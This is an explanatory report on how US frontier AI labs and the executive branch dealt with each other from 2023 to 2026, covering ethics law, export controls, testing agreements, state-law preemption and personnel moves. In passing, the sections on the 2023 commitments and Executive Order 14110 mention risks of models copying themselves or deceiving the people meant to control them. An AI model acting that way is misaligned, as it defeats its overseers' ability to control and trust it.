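# Relations between frontier AI labs and the US executive branch, and how personnel choices strain them

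## Who makes AI policy in the executive branch, and what it can do to a lab

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. In American politics the term mostly means Anthropic and OpenAI, and less often Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The executive branch is the president, the White House staff and the federal departments and agencies under them. Since 2023 the labs and the executive branch have needed each other and often quarrelled. The labs want federal contracts, permission to sell abroad and a chance to be heard when officials make decisions, and the government wants their models. They disagree about how much regulation AI needs, what the armed forces may do with a model, and how to handle China.

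Several of the worst disputes between the labs and the executive branch have been over personnel. In April 2026 Collin Burns lost a post at a federal AI centre after four days. That summer White House officials objected when OpenAI hired Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House a year earlier. The movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts deal with is known in Washington as the revolving door. Critics worry that it leads to regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the companies they should govern. How much any one of these moves could matter depends on the powers of the offices involved and on what the law lets people do after they leave.

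### The offices

No single official is in charge of AI, and the desk that matters most has moved every few months.

The White House chief of staff manages the president's staff and time and settles disputes between departments. Susie Wiles held the job until November 2026, when Trump gave it to Stephen Miller, according to WFTV's *Susie Wiles, Chief of Staff to leave White House* (2026). Accounts of her part in AI policy differ. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that she did not usually deal with AI day to day. After she left, The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* called her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months, who coordinated all the departments with a stake. Both accounts can be roughly right if her role grew over the summer.

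The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is a small White House staff that writes strategy. Its best-known document is the AI Action Plan, the administration's programme for AI, published on July 23, 2025. OSTP can propose almost anything but depends on other agencies to carry out its proposals.

The "AI czar" was an adviser to the president with a broad brief and no department. Trump gave the job to David Sacks, a venture capitalist, in December 2024. According to Axios, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another Silicon Valley figure, were the main architects of the administration's AI agenda. Sacks gave up the post in March 2026, and Krishnan arranged to leave at the end of June to start an outside institution for AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, the White House's economic staff, took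 over most of their work, including the campaign for preemption, the overriding of state AI laws by federal law.

Security questions go to two other White House bodies. The National Security Council reconciles the views of the diplomats, the military and the intelligence agencies before they reach the president. The National Cyber Director advises on the defence of computer networks, which came to involve AI once models became good at finding software flaws. Sean Cairncross, the director in 2026, fell out with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over who should lead. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved and that Bessent thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokeswoman said the two were working closely together. The Treasury does not oversee AI testing, but Bessent became involved because banks and other companies trusted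 him and brought him their worries.

The Commerce Department has stronger powers: it runs export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. The Biden administration founded the centre as the AI Safety Institute, and by November 2026 its name had changed again, to CAISSI. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is a very large customer and decides what terms it will accept from suppliers.

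In October 2026 Trump added another layer, a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members included the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. It reported to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal…* (2026). Accounts of who led it differed slightly. The Associated Press named Clayton, while Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that Clayton and the FTC chairman led it jointly.

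### How officials can help or hurt a lab

Most of the pressure comes in one of eight forms.

- Contracts: an agency can buy from a lab, decline to, or attach conditions. Under the AI Action Plan, frontier models that the government buys must reflect "objective truth" and not ideological bias, as the law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) told clients.
- Supply-chain risk designations: an agency formally finds that a supplier is too risky for government systems, which can bar it from contracts. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic in 2026, using two different statutes.
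- Export controls: the Commerce Department can forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreigners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed such controls on Anthropic in June 2026. They have little grip on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, once the files are public.
- Pre-release testing: government staff examine a model before the public gets it. A worrying result gives officials a reason to ask for changes or delay, even if the lab submitted the model voluntarily.
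- Executive orders: the president instructs agencies, so a lab feels the order through what those agencies then buy, test or enforce. A mild example is the order of September 29, 2026 that told agencies to say "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which Ou (2026), in Xinhua's *美国国家情报总监出任白宫AI事务主管*, reported from the Wall Street Journal.
- Investigations: the FTC can demand documents and testimony from a company it suspects of deceiving consumers. Answering is expensive even if no charge follows.
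- Access to meetings: officials choose whom they see. Wiles helped to reopen lines of communication with Anthropic in 2026, Axios reported, so at some point those lines had closed.
- Warnings through the press: an official, often unnamed, tells a reporter that a company is in trouble or that a colleague was right to punish it. "He's fixing a problem," one senior official told Axios about Lutnick, just after the letter to Anthropic.

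A lab can challenge a designation or an export order in court, but it can't sue over informal methods such as withholding an invitation. This makes such methods easy for officials to use and hard for outsiders to document.

### What the labs hold in return

The labs' main asset is their models, partly because officials want to use them and partly because officials fear them. In June 2026, within days of putting Anthropic's models under export controls, Lutnick was at the G7 summit leading talks about wider access to advanced models. Bessent's alarm about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial system led Wiles to help restore contact with the company.

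The labs also know things about their models that the government doesn't. Cairncross's head of policy was leaving that June, and Axios described his departure as a further loss of technical expertise. Because the government has few specialists, officials have to ask the companies how a model works and what it can do, and the answers shape what officials think is possible.

Money for lobbyists and campaigns also plays a part. Lobbying fees across all industries give an idea of the price of access. In a letter to 16 inspectors general, Senator Warren's office (2026) put the 2025 fees of Ballard Partners, a firm whose alumni include Wiles, at more than $88 million, up 350 percent in a year. Those fees came from clients in every industry, so they are weak evidence about the labs in particular.

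Finally, a lab can go to court, as Anthropic did over its designation. Other companies may also work against it through the same channels. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, took concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent.

### Conflicts of interest in office, and the case of David Sacks

Two sections of the federal criminal code are the main legal limits on conflicts of interest when people move between government and industry. Section 208 of Title 18 applies while a person is in government, and forbids officials to take a substantial part in a matter that affects their own financial interests, or those of a spouse, a business partner or a company they are negotiating with for a job. Officials with a conflict usually sell the asset or stay out of the matter (recusal), but they can also receive a waiver, a written finding that they may take part anyway.

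Waivers matter most for special government employees, temporary officials who may serve no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The category exists so the government can borrow experts who would not give up their careers to serve. Congress gave these employees looser rules in exchange for the time limit. For example, they may keep drawing pay from a private employer.

David Sacks's appointment as White House AI and crypto czar did not require him to sell or publicly disclose his assets, though he still had to recuse himself from conflicts, according to Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). In March 2025 he received a waiver for digital asset matters "of general applicability", as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. That phrase covers rules for a whole industry, not a dispute involving one company. In June,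 Axios (2025) reported on a White House memo that described him as selling his holdings in companies such as xAI and Meta, and he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had already divested about $200 million in crypto-related assets.

The administration could fairly say that he had sold the holdings that posed the most obvious conflicts and had paperwork for the rest, but critics said the rest was enormous. He and Craft Ventures kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2025). Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" because they lacked a rigorous, objective analysis. Her objection is serious because a policy that helps AI companies in general also helps someone with stakes in 400 of them.

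In September 2025, eight lawmakers also asked Sacks how many of his 130 permitted days he had used, in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2025). If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on July 25. Craft Ventures had said that he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only the days he worked as czar.

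Whether that is plausible depends on what he did in California. Under the guidance the lawmakers cited, any day with more than trivial government work counts. The Justice Department has long treated part of a day as a full day for related 60-day limits, and the Office of Government Ethics' *Days of Service by Special Government Employees* (2007) confirms that reading. A few White House calls from home could therefore count as a full day. The officials keep their own count, and nothing forces them out when it reaches 130, as the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, complained.

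*David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Sacks stepped down in March 2026 because his 130 days were over. Spread over the fourteen months since the inauguration, that is about two days a week, which seems like little time for one of the two main architects of a national AI policy. He could lawfully have worked somewhat more, since the limit applies to any 365-day window. After stepping down, he became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers.

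### After government: section 207

After an official leaves government, Section 207 restricts calls, letters and meetings in which the former official tries to influence the government on someone else's behalf. It does not bar anyone from taking a job, whoever the employer is, as the Office of Government Ethics (2016) has pointed out. The restriction periods below come from the statute's text in govinfo's *Title 18*.

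| Who | How long | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Every former official | For life | Represent someone in a matter with specific parties, such as a contract or investigation, that they worked on personally and substantially |
| Every former official | Two years | Represent someone in such a matter if it was pending under their responsibility in their last year |
| Trade and treaty negotiators | One year | Use confidential information to represent, help or advise anyone on those negotiations |
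| Senior staff | One year | Contact their old department for anyone seeking official action |
| Very senior staff | Two years | Contact their old department, or any top official elsewhere in the executive branch, for anyone seeking official action |
| Senior and very senior staff | One year | Represent or advise a foreign government or party in order to influence US officials |

Officials usually count as "senior" if they are paid at least 86.5 percent of level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials, though some White House appointees count regardless of pay. "Very senior" officials are the vice president, cabinet-level officials and the highest rank of White House aide. A special government employee who served fewer than 60 days in their final year is exempt from the one-year ban on senior staff.

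These thresholds allow some lobbying that looks forbidden. *Former Trump Officials Are Lobbying the Agencies They Just Left* (Shaw, 2026) cites the case of Harrison Fields, who was a deputy press secretary until August 2025. His new firm's disclosures for the second quarter of 2026, less than a year after he left, name him as a lobbyist and list the Commerce Department and the White House as offices the firm lobbied. Shaw considers this legal. Fields's post may have fallen below the threshold for senior staff, or a colleague may have made the White House contacts, since disclosure forms don't show which lobbyist approached which office.

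Presidents have often added stricter rules through an ethics pledge that political appointees sign when they join. Trump's first-term pledge barred appointees from lobbying their old agencies for five years, but he revoked it in his last hours in office. Biden's pledge set the period at two years. It also banned "shadow lobbying" (coaching lobbyists from behind the scenes) for one year, according to The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025).

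Trump cancelled Biden's ethics rules on January 20, 2025 and did not replace them. Campaign Legal Center's *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm* reported this that week. Warren's office wrote in February 2026 that there was still no ethics pledge, and Shaw found none in July. As of August 2026, the Office of Government Ethics' list of legal advisories included no guidance on a new pledge. As far as these sources show, only the statutes and ordinary ethics regulations bind second-term appointees.

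The missing pledge also affects people entering government. The Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group, counted at least 47 former lobbyists who held or were nominated to senior political posts by April 2026. In *Stopping the Revolving Door*, it estimated that the pledges of the previous three administrations would have barred or limited more than 15 of them.

### A worked example

Suppose a full-time OSTP adviser, senior but not very senior, leaves on June 30 to run policy for a frontier lab.

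An official who is seeking a job at a lab must keep out of matters that affect it, even before she leaves government. The State Department's *Seeking Employment and Post-Government Restrictions* (2024) explains this rule for its own staff. Some officials must also notify their agency within three days of starting negotiations, according to the law firm Wiley's guide *Hiring From the Federal Government*.

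She can start work at the lab on July 1, but for the next year she may not ask anyone in the Executive Office of the President to do anything for her employer. The ethics office can split a large department into separate units for this purpose, but not the Executive Office, so her ban covers the chief of staff, the National Security Council and the National Cyber Director as well as her old colleagues at OSTP. It also covers the president and vice president. Trump could not lift the ban for her, because the waiver power in section 207 excludes Executive Office staff.

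She can, however, call the commerce secretary on July 2, lobby Congress, or call the Pentagon about a contract, unless she worked on that contract or was responsible for it in government. If she helped decide whether the lab should get an export licence, she can never argue that case for the lab before any agency or court. Having written half of the AI Action Plan would not restrict her, because the ban covers only matters involving specific parties, and a general policy has none.

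She has even more freedom inside the lab. She can draft letters for a colleague to sign, explain which officials care about what, and suggest when to call. Biden's pledge would have barred her for a year from coaching the lab's lobbyists this way. Section 207 generally does not restrict such advice, except in cases involving trade talks, treaties and foreign governments. She may also give an agency purely technical information about a model, under procedures the agency accepts, and testify under oath.

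If she had been one of the president's most senior aides, she would have been barred for two years from making the call to the commerce secretary, but she could still have called an ordinary test engineer at CAISI.

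## 2023 to January 2025: cooperation under Biden, and the officials who later joined labs

Under President Biden, the frontier labs told the government about their models, and later let it test them, mostly under voluntary agreements. The administration imposed requirements twice, through a reporting rule that affected very few companies and an export rule that it published a week before leaving office. Trump's officials inherited these arrangements in January 2025, when many of the people who had built them needed new jobs.

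### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Harris called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On July 21 those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, announced a set of promises, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The full text, which OpenAI reprinted, contains eight commitments. The companies would work with outside experts to attack their own models and find dangerous abilities (red-teaming). They would share what they learned about risks with governments and each other, guard the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also mark AI-made audio and images, publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such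 as cancer and climate change. The red-teaming promise was the most specific, and included testing whether models could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, discover software flaws, control physical equipment, or copy themselves.

Where the companies' July 2023 promises concerned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and so required nothing new for products already on sale. The text set no penalty for a breach, and the companies intended the promises to last only until regulation covered the same issues. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, presented them as a practical contribution to the debate over new laws. Anthropic also backed them.

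### Executive Order 14110 and the compute threshold

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Its toughest provision used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The text in the Federal Register (2023) told the commerce secretary to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". That meant a general model that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping amateurs make a biological weapon, by automating cyberattacks, or by deceiving the people meant to control it. The company had to report:

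- what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model did in red-team tests, and what the company had done about the results.

Until the Commerce Department worked out a better definition, the order used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster, running flat out, would reach 10^26 in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. (Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic.)

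GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time fell below the reporting threshold, as Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* pointed out, but the next generation was likely to cross it. The rule didn't require a licence or let officials stop a release.

Companies reacted politely. The next day, the White House (2023) published a page of endorsements in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the order "another critical step forward". Kent Walker of Alphabet, Google's parent company, was more guarded and said the company was reviewing it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears on that page. A few days later, Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) welcomed the new work for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and called for Congress and the administration to provide more money for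 it. The post also described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of internal safety rules, as a possible prototype for regulation but not a substitute. It did not discuss the reporting threshold.

Start-ups and their investors were less happy with the order. On November 3 a group of academics, venture capitalists and heads of AI start-ups published an open letter warning that it could stifle innovation (*The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI*, 2024). They wanted rules that left room for open-source AI. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Biden's AI executive order slams small entities* (2023), called the order an early Christmas present for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

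This was an early form of the charge of regulatory capture, that large companies welcome rules their small competitors can't afford to follow. The charge is hard to sustain for 2023, because under the order a start-up that trained ordinary models far below 10^26 operations, on a modest cluster, had nothing to report. It made more sense as a prediction, since computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold would have caught smaller companies in time. But Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

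### Paul Christiano and the AI Safety Institute

The administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to carry out part of the order. In February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic policy aide, as its first director, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

The next senior appointment, that of Paul Christiano, caused a row. Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and started a project for testing frontier models that became part of the evaluation group METR, according to his biography from NIST (2024). He was also known for estimating a 50 percent chance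 that AI development ends in "doom".

In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing at least two anonymous sources, reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. It said that the appointment came directly from Raimondo, and one source claimed that the agency had rushed the hire through without anyone knowing. Staff reportedly feared for NIST's objectivity because of Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its members often worry about AI catastrophe. Longtermism is the related view that gives priority to humanity's long-term future.

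Some of the unease was on the record. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties complained to NIST about a lack of openness over the institute's planned research grants. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that Biden's order required, and wrote on X that a quick hire deserved celebration. But he sympathised with NIST's scientists, who were used to careful measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks. He said Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it drove out the best of them.

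Raimondo went ahead and named Christiano head of AI safety on April 16. She announced four other appointees with him and called them "the best in their fields", according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. This confirms the appointment and her support for it, but not that she imposed him on the agency or that anyone had threatened to leave. After the announcement, an Ars Technica article reposted on NewsBlur still described the staff's opposition as rumour.

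In VentureBeat's account, future colleagues objected to Christiano's beliefs, but nobody objected to his past work for OpenAI, even though his new job included advising on tests of frontier models.

The labs worked with the institute despite the dispute. On August 29, 2024, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements also provided for joint research on how to measure abilities and risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either lab could have withdrawn.

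Anthropic had wanted this sort of testing since at least November 2023, when it argued that independent tests would give governments and customers objective information and help smaller companies compete. OpenAI still supported federal testing in March 2025, when it sent the Trump White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan (OpenAI, 2025). It wanted the testing to remain voluntary, with participating companies getting protection from state AI laws in return.

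### The chip-export rule of January 2025

The Commerce Department's rule on "AI diffusion", published in Biden's last full week, was much more contentious. It controlled where advanced AI chips could go by sorting countries into three tiers. Close allies in the top tier faced few restrictions. The rule kept existing strict limits on the bottom tier, which included about two dozen countries, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Brookings, in an analysis hostile to the rule, counted roughly 150 countries in the middle tier. Buyers there could get up to the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth around $40 million, without a licence.

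The rule also restricted the export of some model weights. An analyst told TechTarget that this was new and called the exemption for open-source models "strange". The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, said most of the requirements would apply 120 days after publication. The next administration therefore had time to reconsider them before they took effect.

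Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", as reported in Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025). Google objected that new rules should not disproportionately burden American cloud companies, according to Just Security. The two leading labs disagreed with each other about the rule.

Anthropic wanted the rule kept and tightened. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), it argued that computing power decides who can build the best models, and that America should use its lead while it has one. It estimated that by 2027, training could cost ten times more in countries limited to older chips. It cited smugglers who hid processors in fake pregnancy bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters, and warned that buyers could stay under the 1,700-chip limit by splitting their orders. For these reasons, it asked for a lower limit and more money for enforcement.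 It was willing to let middle-tier countries with secure data centres buy more chips through agreements between governments. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic also wanted to stop China from buying Nvidia's less powerful H20 chip.

OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but move many more countries into the top one and abolish national caps on computing power. Only countries with a record of letting chips leak would have stayed in the middle tier. Its reasons were both commercial and strategic, since it expected that fewer countries would build on Chinese systems if more built on American ones. Both labs wanted to keep China behind, but they disagreed about whether the bigger danger was chips leaking through third countries or those countries turning to Chinese suppliers.

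The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which had issued the rule, called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

### The officials who went to the labs

Political appointees normally lose their jobs when a new president takes office, and AI companies were hiring. The fullest count of former Biden officials in the industry comes from the Revolving Door Project, which wants a future Democratic administration to keep them out of senior AI posts. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) found 98 former senior officials across the AI industry, a category that includes chipmakers, investors and lobbying groups. The Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), published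 a few days later, counted 22 of them at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta, and named four each at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Official | Lab | Work under Biden | Work at the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katrina Mulligan | OpenAI | Senior Pentagon official for special operations and low-intensity conflict | Heads national security partnerships with the government |
| Sasha Baker | OpenAI | Pentagon and National Security Council | National security policy |
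| Morgan Dwyer | OpenAI | Directed the building of a $39 billion investment portfolio at the Commerce Department's CHIPS office, which funds chip manufacturing | Not stated |
| Benjamin Schwartz | OpenAI | Led the CHIPS office's national security division | Not stated |
| Tarun Chhabra | Anthropic | National Security Council staff | Has testified to the Senate for the company |
| Joel Meyer | Anthropic | Senior posts at Homeland Security, where he set up its first AI task force | Heads work with civilian federal agencies |
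| Benjamin Della Rocca | Anthropic | National Security Council staff | Not stated |
| Kristine Lee | Anthropic | National Security Council staff | Not stated |

The Project gives no starting dates. Chhabra was representing Anthropic by December 2, 2025, when he testified to the Senate about China's technology strategy and the importance of computing power (Chhabra, 2025). Mulligan's and Meyer's jobs involve selling to or working with the government directly, so the restrictions in section 207 could affect their daily work. The restrictions matter less to someone who only writes policy papers.

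Elizabeth Kelly and Ben Buchanan, who was Biden's special adviser on AI, often appear in lists of Biden officials hired by Anthropic. The Project's article names neither of them, but it leaves ten of Anthropic's fourteen such hires unnamed, so the omission is weak evidence either way. Kelly announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving the AI Safety Institute, which was then facing layoffs (Fortune, 2025). Her case would be the most sensitive, because she ran the institute when it signed its testing agreement with Anthropic. Section 207 would probably bar her for life from representing the company to the government over that agreement.

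These numbers don't show that Biden's AI team moved to the labs as a group. Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of Biden's caution on AI, looked up 35 of his former staff who had dealt with AI policy and found that most of the leading ones had gone to universities and think tanks. The Project also acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out some senior civil servants who had planned to stay.

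Anthropic nevertheless took most of the political blame. In March 2026, David Sacks said on X that Biden's AI staff had gone there, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). OpenAI had hired more Biden officials overall, though the Project's figures don't separate AI specialists from other staff. If hiring Democrats had been enough to damage a lab's standing with Trump's White House, OpenAI should have suffered at least as much. Anthropic also disagreed with the administration on chip exports, and its leaders had argued for strict controls before the company did so in its April 2025 filing.

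## 2025: Trump's AI agenda and the first quarrels with Anthropic and OpenAI

Trump's second administration treated AI mainly as a race with China and believed American companies would win if the government removed obstacles. Most of the industry welcomed this approach. Anthropic supported much of the programme but fought the administration over state laws and chip exports, and by October 2025 the White House AI czar was publicly attacking the company. OpenAI got on much better with the White House, though it had its most awkward moment of the year when it asked for money.

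### The new course

Three days after revoking Biden's Executive Order 14110, Trump signed a short order of his own. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done because of Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever got in the way of American "dominance" in AI. It gave Trump's science, security and AI advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

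Vice President JD Vance explained the thinking at an international summit in Paris on February 11. He said the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also cast doubt on companies that ask for regulation, saying that when a "massive incumbent" wants safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent (quoted in Harrison, 2025, *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*). Sacks made much the same argument against Anthropic eight months later.

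The AI Action Plan came out on July 23, a day after the 180 days ran out. OSTP staff, among them Dean Ball, drafted it. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three parts:

- Innovation: agencies would look for rules that hold AI back and repeal them, and review FTC investigations begun under Biden. NIST would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to AI risk. The government would also encourage open-weight models, which start-ups can use without depending on one supplier.
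- Infrastructure: data centres and power plants would get faster environmental permits, and some could go on federal land. The military and the intelligence agencies would get specially secured data centres.
- Diplomacy and security: the government would help companies sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. It would also extend export controls to more of the parts inside chipmaking machines, and explore using location checks on advanced chips to find smuggled ones.

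Trump issued three executive orders alongside the plan, covering data-centre permits, AI exports and "woke AI" in government, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The administration argues that AI is a race whose winner gets the economic growth and the military advantage, so delay is dangerous and a rule has to be worth the delay it causes. *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House's official summary, promises that winning will bring "a new era of human flourishing". It also says America has fallen behind on electricity, because its capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China's grid has grown quickly. Few people at the frontier labs would have disagreed with that point about electricity.

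The plan took dangerous models more seriously than Vance's speech might suggest. It said that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, and proposed a military research programme on the problem. It also warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The administration had dropped Biden's reporting rule but kept the testing centre, CAISI, and the plan put it in charge of testing for those risks together with the labs.

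In its published response, Anthropic welcomed the sections on infrastructure, government adoption and safety testing, and pointed out that many of the recommendations matched what it had suggested to OSTP in March. It still wanted strict export controls and a standard for what AI developers must disclose.

### The fight over state laws

The Action Plan proposed steering federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules, without interfering with their right to pass "prudent laws". This fairly mild proposal came three weeks after Congress rejected a much stronger one.

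The case for preemption is that a company selling an AI product nationwide has to obey the law in every state where it has customers. State legislatures considered about 600 AI bills in 2024, and about 100 became law, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Start-ups often can't afford the lawyers that large companies can hire to keep track of these laws. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman told Senator Ted Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules, PBS reported.

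Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to get a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into that summer's budget bill. Democrats objected, and so did most Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary. According to Axios (2025), some Republican senators thought their states already had useful AI laws and disliked a provision that put popular grants for internet access at risk. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, defended state rules on robocalls, deepfakes and driverless cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

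Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain laws. She then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the moratorium entirely. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the amendment passed 99 to 1 on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Cruz must therefore have voted to delete his own provision. The vote is poor evidence that nearly every senator opposed preemption, because supporters had little reason to keep defending the moratorium once the deal had collapsed.

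Trump then did by executive order what he could without Congress. The order of December 11, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave three reasons. Fifty sets of rules burden companies, and start-ups most of all. Some states push developers to build ideology into their models: Trump's example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force a model to produce false results. And some state laws reach beyond state borders, which only the federal government may do. He gave several agencies jobs:

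- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force that would do nothing except challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the "onerous" ones. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allowed.
- Other agencies would consider making their grants depend on a state's agreeing not to pass or enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrode state ones.
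- The FTC would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides a state law that makes models alter truthful answers.

A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and money. Trump still needed Congress to preempt state laws, and he told Sacks and the science adviser to draft a bill. The bill had to leave in place state laws on child safety and on a state's own use of AI, along with most state rules for data centres. The order also gave Sacks a lot of influence for an adviser limited to 130 working days a year, since each of its six operative sections either assigned him a task or required others to consult him.

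The order did not mention SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported. But the Commerce Department's list was to include laws that violate the First Amendment by making developers disclose information, and SB 53 requires developers to disclose information.

### Anthropic's lobbying and its Democrats

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols for frontier models and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic's support for it is the best-known part of the company's quarrel with the White House over state AI laws, which began that spring with the proposed moratorium on such laws.

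In May, Albergotti, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported in Semafor that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against preemption. The lobbying irritated the White House staff who worked on AI. At a White House meeting, according to one anonymous source, officials complained about it and "called out" Anthropic for hiring Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra. Ben Buchanan was advising the company. The staff were also annoyed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for predicting that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

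This is the earliest sign that the hires themselves bothered the administration. It comes from one person's account, but two people later gave The Information a similar one, saying that the hiring of several former Biden staff had "aggravated" Trump officials. Anthropic seems to have noticed. By June, after months of searching, it was close to giving its top government relations job to a Republican, but it called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

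A suspicious official would have seen this as confirmation. Anthropic did have Republicans on its policy staff, including the lobbyist Mary Croghan. Co-founder Jack Clark said the company was bringing in someone else as its main contact in Washington, but he wouldn't say which party that person belonged to. A lobbyist whom officials trusted might have kept the disagreement over preemption from turning into a judgement about the whole company. But Anthropic would still have opposed the moratorium with a Republican in charge of government relations, and that opposition also angered officials.

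### Chips for the Gulf and for China

In May 2025 the administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips in return for investment in America. Officials expected this to draw the two countries closer to America and crowd China out. Buchanan, a main architect of the Biden rule that had restricted such sales, opposed the deal, according to Albergotti's source.

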